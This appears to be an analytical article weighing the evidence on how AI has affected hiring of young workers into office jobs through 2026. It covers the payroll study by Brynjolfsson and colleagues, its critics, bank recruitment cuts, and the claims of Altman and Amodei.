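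Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other groups (89 instead of 110 for every 100 employed at the start). This gap was 15% in July 2025. There was no comparable gap for more experienced workers in the same occupations.

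The difference comes from employers hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. Those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly ask AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. The researchers took this distinction from records of how people use Anthropic's model Claude.

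A gap of this size barely affects total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022, so the shortfall is about 1% of all jobs in the sample. Employment grew by about 6% across the sample and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The first of the six findings Brynjolfsson and colleagues list is that job losses were not widespread.

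Critics attacked the study as soon as its first version came out in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Exposed jobs also differ from others in ways unrelated to exposure, and one of those differences could have caused the gap. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT, and many office jobs became remote, which makes beginners harder to train. The researchers tested such explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in the relevant respect. The table shows the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, for ages 22 to 25.

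| What the comparison allows for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimated gap, though the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of rates on office work. Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, and if recent graduates are less well prepared, employers might be hiring fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. With all three adjustments, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out the possibility of no gap.

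Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that AI may harm educated workers more because language models are best at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach. If so, controlling for education removes part of the effect they are trying to measure. This is plausible but hard to test. A better answer is that the pattern also appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees. Among these occupations, employment fell in the most exposed and grew in the least exposed, a difference that extends to workers up to age 30.

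Another objection, that exposed jobs have merely returned to normal after a pandemic boom, explains less than half of their decline relative to the least exposed jobs. Their lead over those jobs grew by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the boom by late 2022, and the other 17 came afterwards.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. In a large census survey, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was only 2.2 points, against 13.2 in the payroll data, and the margin of error around the survey's estimate includes zero. The payroll sample has too many large firms and exposed jobs to represent the country, and some young people may have found work at small firms outside it. But the two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23.1 points in the payroll data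 and 21.3 in the survey. Most of the disagreement is in education, health and public administration. The 19% is therefore doubtful for the whole country but a better guide to the kind of office work done at banks and technology companies.

The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that other studies have found weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain since 2022. AI probably explains part of the shortfall. The 9 points that remain after allowing for education are a more cautious starting point for estimating its effect than the original 18.

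### The missing office jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an analysis of office workers of all ages by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The two organisations extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in white-collar employment to the present. On that trend, the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the 31.9 million it has. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

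"The missing workers aren't being laid off," the researchers wrote. They said employers had never hired them. This agrees with the payroll study, but the comparison is weaker. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young people with others of the same age over the same years. This estimate compares white-collar employment with a projection of its earlier trend, so anything that has changed since 2019 could have contributed to the gap. A slowdown in employment growth of about two-thirds of a percentage point a year since then, for whatever reason, would account for all 1.5 million missing workers.

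The researchers named higher interest rates and the end of heavy pandemic hiring as possible causes, and the timing supports them. The main office industries have been losing jobs since late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026). ChatGPT was only weeks old at the end of that year, and no employer had reorganised its work around it. Something else must have started the decline, though AI may have prolonged it.

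The same report also shows that, in industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements aimed at beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. Across the economy, the share hardly changed. A general slowdown would have affected the share across the economy too, but industries that hired too many beginners in 2021 and 2022 would also show a fall, even without AI.

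Some economists see no clear effect on jobs. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, a paper from the investment firm Apollo, Edlich and Slok (2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Claude to do. They found no detectable change in employment in the occupations where people use AI most, but real wage growth in those occupations was 6.7% lower. They concluded that companies were keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, by contrast, found a large difference in young people's employment and little in their basic pay. The employment results can both be right, because a comparison of whole occupations can miss a fall confined to beginners, but the pay results are harder to reconcile.

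Economists at RBC, a Canadian bank, thought it was too early to blame AI for a lasting change in employment. They reasoned that if software were replacing workers on a large scale, output per hour would be rising fast, as it did when computers and the internet spread and it grew by more than 3% a year. When they wrote, it was growing at an annual rate of 0.8%. This is a good argument against mass replacement, but a company that stops hiring a few beginners would hardly affect national productivity. RBC also found that employment had departed furthest from its earlier trend in finance, insurance and information services.

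### Banking

Large banks are shrinking slowly, if at all. HSBC, Barclays and National Australia Bank have cut or plan to cut between 2% and 6% of their staff, and they say this is mostly for reasons other than AI. According to *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold* (Short, 2026), Bank of America wants to keep its headcount flat while it uses AI to become more efficient. In June, it was still taking on 2,000 summer interns and 2,000 full-time recruits.

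Recruitment of beginners has fallen much faster at some banks. Debasish Patnaik, who leads McKinsey's AI consulting arm, told Short that banks were cutting their intakes of junior analysts by as much as two-thirds. A bank that cut its yearly intake from 300 analysts to 100 would hire 1,000 fewer people over five years, but layoff counts would not include this drop. Patnaik expected banks to keep some graduate recruitment because "today's junior analysts become tomorrow's managing directors". He also said banks found about 62% of their AI specialists in their junior intakes, which gives them another reason to keep hiring juniors.

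Andre Bonnick, a Warwick University student who wanted a job in finance, was considering a master's degree to give himself another year to apply. If he takes it, he won't count as a bank layoff, and he may not count as unemployed either.

The latest vacancy figures, by contrast, show openings rising in American industries whose jobs seemed among the most vulnerable to AI, Irwin reported. Finance and insurance companies had 162,000 more openings in October 2026 than in September, and professional and business services had 108,000 more. But one month's increase can easily reverse, and the overall hiring rate did not change. An advertisement also takes little effort to write, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI leads employers to post vacancies they are less serious about filling.

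Forecasts for the industry depend heavily on their assumptions. Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, modelled a scenario in which AI replaces tasks and found that unemployment could reach 11.8% by 2032 in financial activities and 21.2% in information industries, according to HR Dive. In another of its scenarios, AI adds jobs by creating new tasks that people do better than machines. Because the 11.8% figure assumes replacement, it is not evidence that replacement will happen.

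Executives have been poor at forecasting AI's effect on their headcount. In McKinsey's surveys, the share who reported that AI had reduced their headcount was less than half the share who had expected a reduction a year earlier. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan Chase suggested in May that companies "may use AI to cover up" having hired people they never needed. If he is right, some of the executives who reported a reduction may have overstated AI's role in it.

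### Altman on entry-level jobs so far

Altman never said how many entry-level office jobs he had expected AI to eliminate by now, so nobody can check whether it has eliminated fewer than he expected. His relief in Sydney was justified if he meant that companies are not dismissing junior staff in large numbers. The payroll records show that young people in jobs exposed to AI left or lost them less often than in 2022.

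If Altman meant that beginners had hardly been affected, he was too relieved. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had reported a substantial employment gap nine months before he spoke, and it was still widening. When an employer never fills a job, the graduate who would have had it is harmed as much as if they had been dismissed.

Dario Amodei's 2025 forecast that half of entry-level office jobs would be gone within five years looks too high so far. The gap for young workers grew from 15% to 19% in the eleven months to June 2026. At that rate it would reach 50% in about 2033, three years later than he forecast, even if AI caused all of it. The rate may change, since the software is improving quickly and companies are still learning to use it.

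The figures also cast doubt on the reason Altman gave for his optimism, that people care about dealing with other people. Customer service workers spend almost all their time dealing with people, yet theirs is one of the occupations in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had fallen substantially. Experience seems to protect workers. Employment of older workers grew faster in occupations that rely on knowledge people gain through practice, such as how to resolve a conflict or coach a colleague. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, but it is broader than Altman's, which comes from his own inbox.

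### Altman on the years ahead

Employment figures from 2026 cannot show whether a jobs apocalypse is coming. Amodei mentioned unemployment of 20%, five times the rate in November, and the official data show nothing close to that yet. But if job losses are small only because AI adoption is at an early stage, as Altman also suggested in Sydney, they should grow.

There is some evidence for this. Brynjolfsson and colleagues grouped American states by how much their workers use Claude. In the states that use it most, employment of young people in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19% from its 2022 level. The fall was smallest in the states that use it least. This does not prove that AI caused the difference, because the states that use Claude most probably include some with many technology companies, which had other reasons to hire less. But it does make it harder to assume that the national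 effect will stay small.

McKinsey is closer to Altman's view. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that the American economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. About 11 million people in shrinking occupations might still have to change occupation, with a range of 6 to 16 million depending on how quickly companies automate and how demand for workers responds. Only about one in seven could switch with little or no retraining. More than 70% of the shrinking employment is in the lower-paid 40% of jobs, much of it in office support, while many of the growing jobs are in healthcare, construction and management and require a licence or certificate.

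Economists who want governments to act do not necessarily expect a collapse. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that sixteen Nobel laureates joined a call in July to prepare for AI's effects on the economy. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argued in November that governments should aim for full employment instead of relying on cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would spend some of the gains from AI on creating jobs in care, education and public services. Altman thinks people want other people to do this kind of work, but Sperling does not assume that employers will create enough of it on their own.

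Altman warned again in October that AI would upend jobs. That is compatible with his doubts about a jobs apocalypse, since an economy can have plenty of jobs while beginners struggle to get the ones they trained for.
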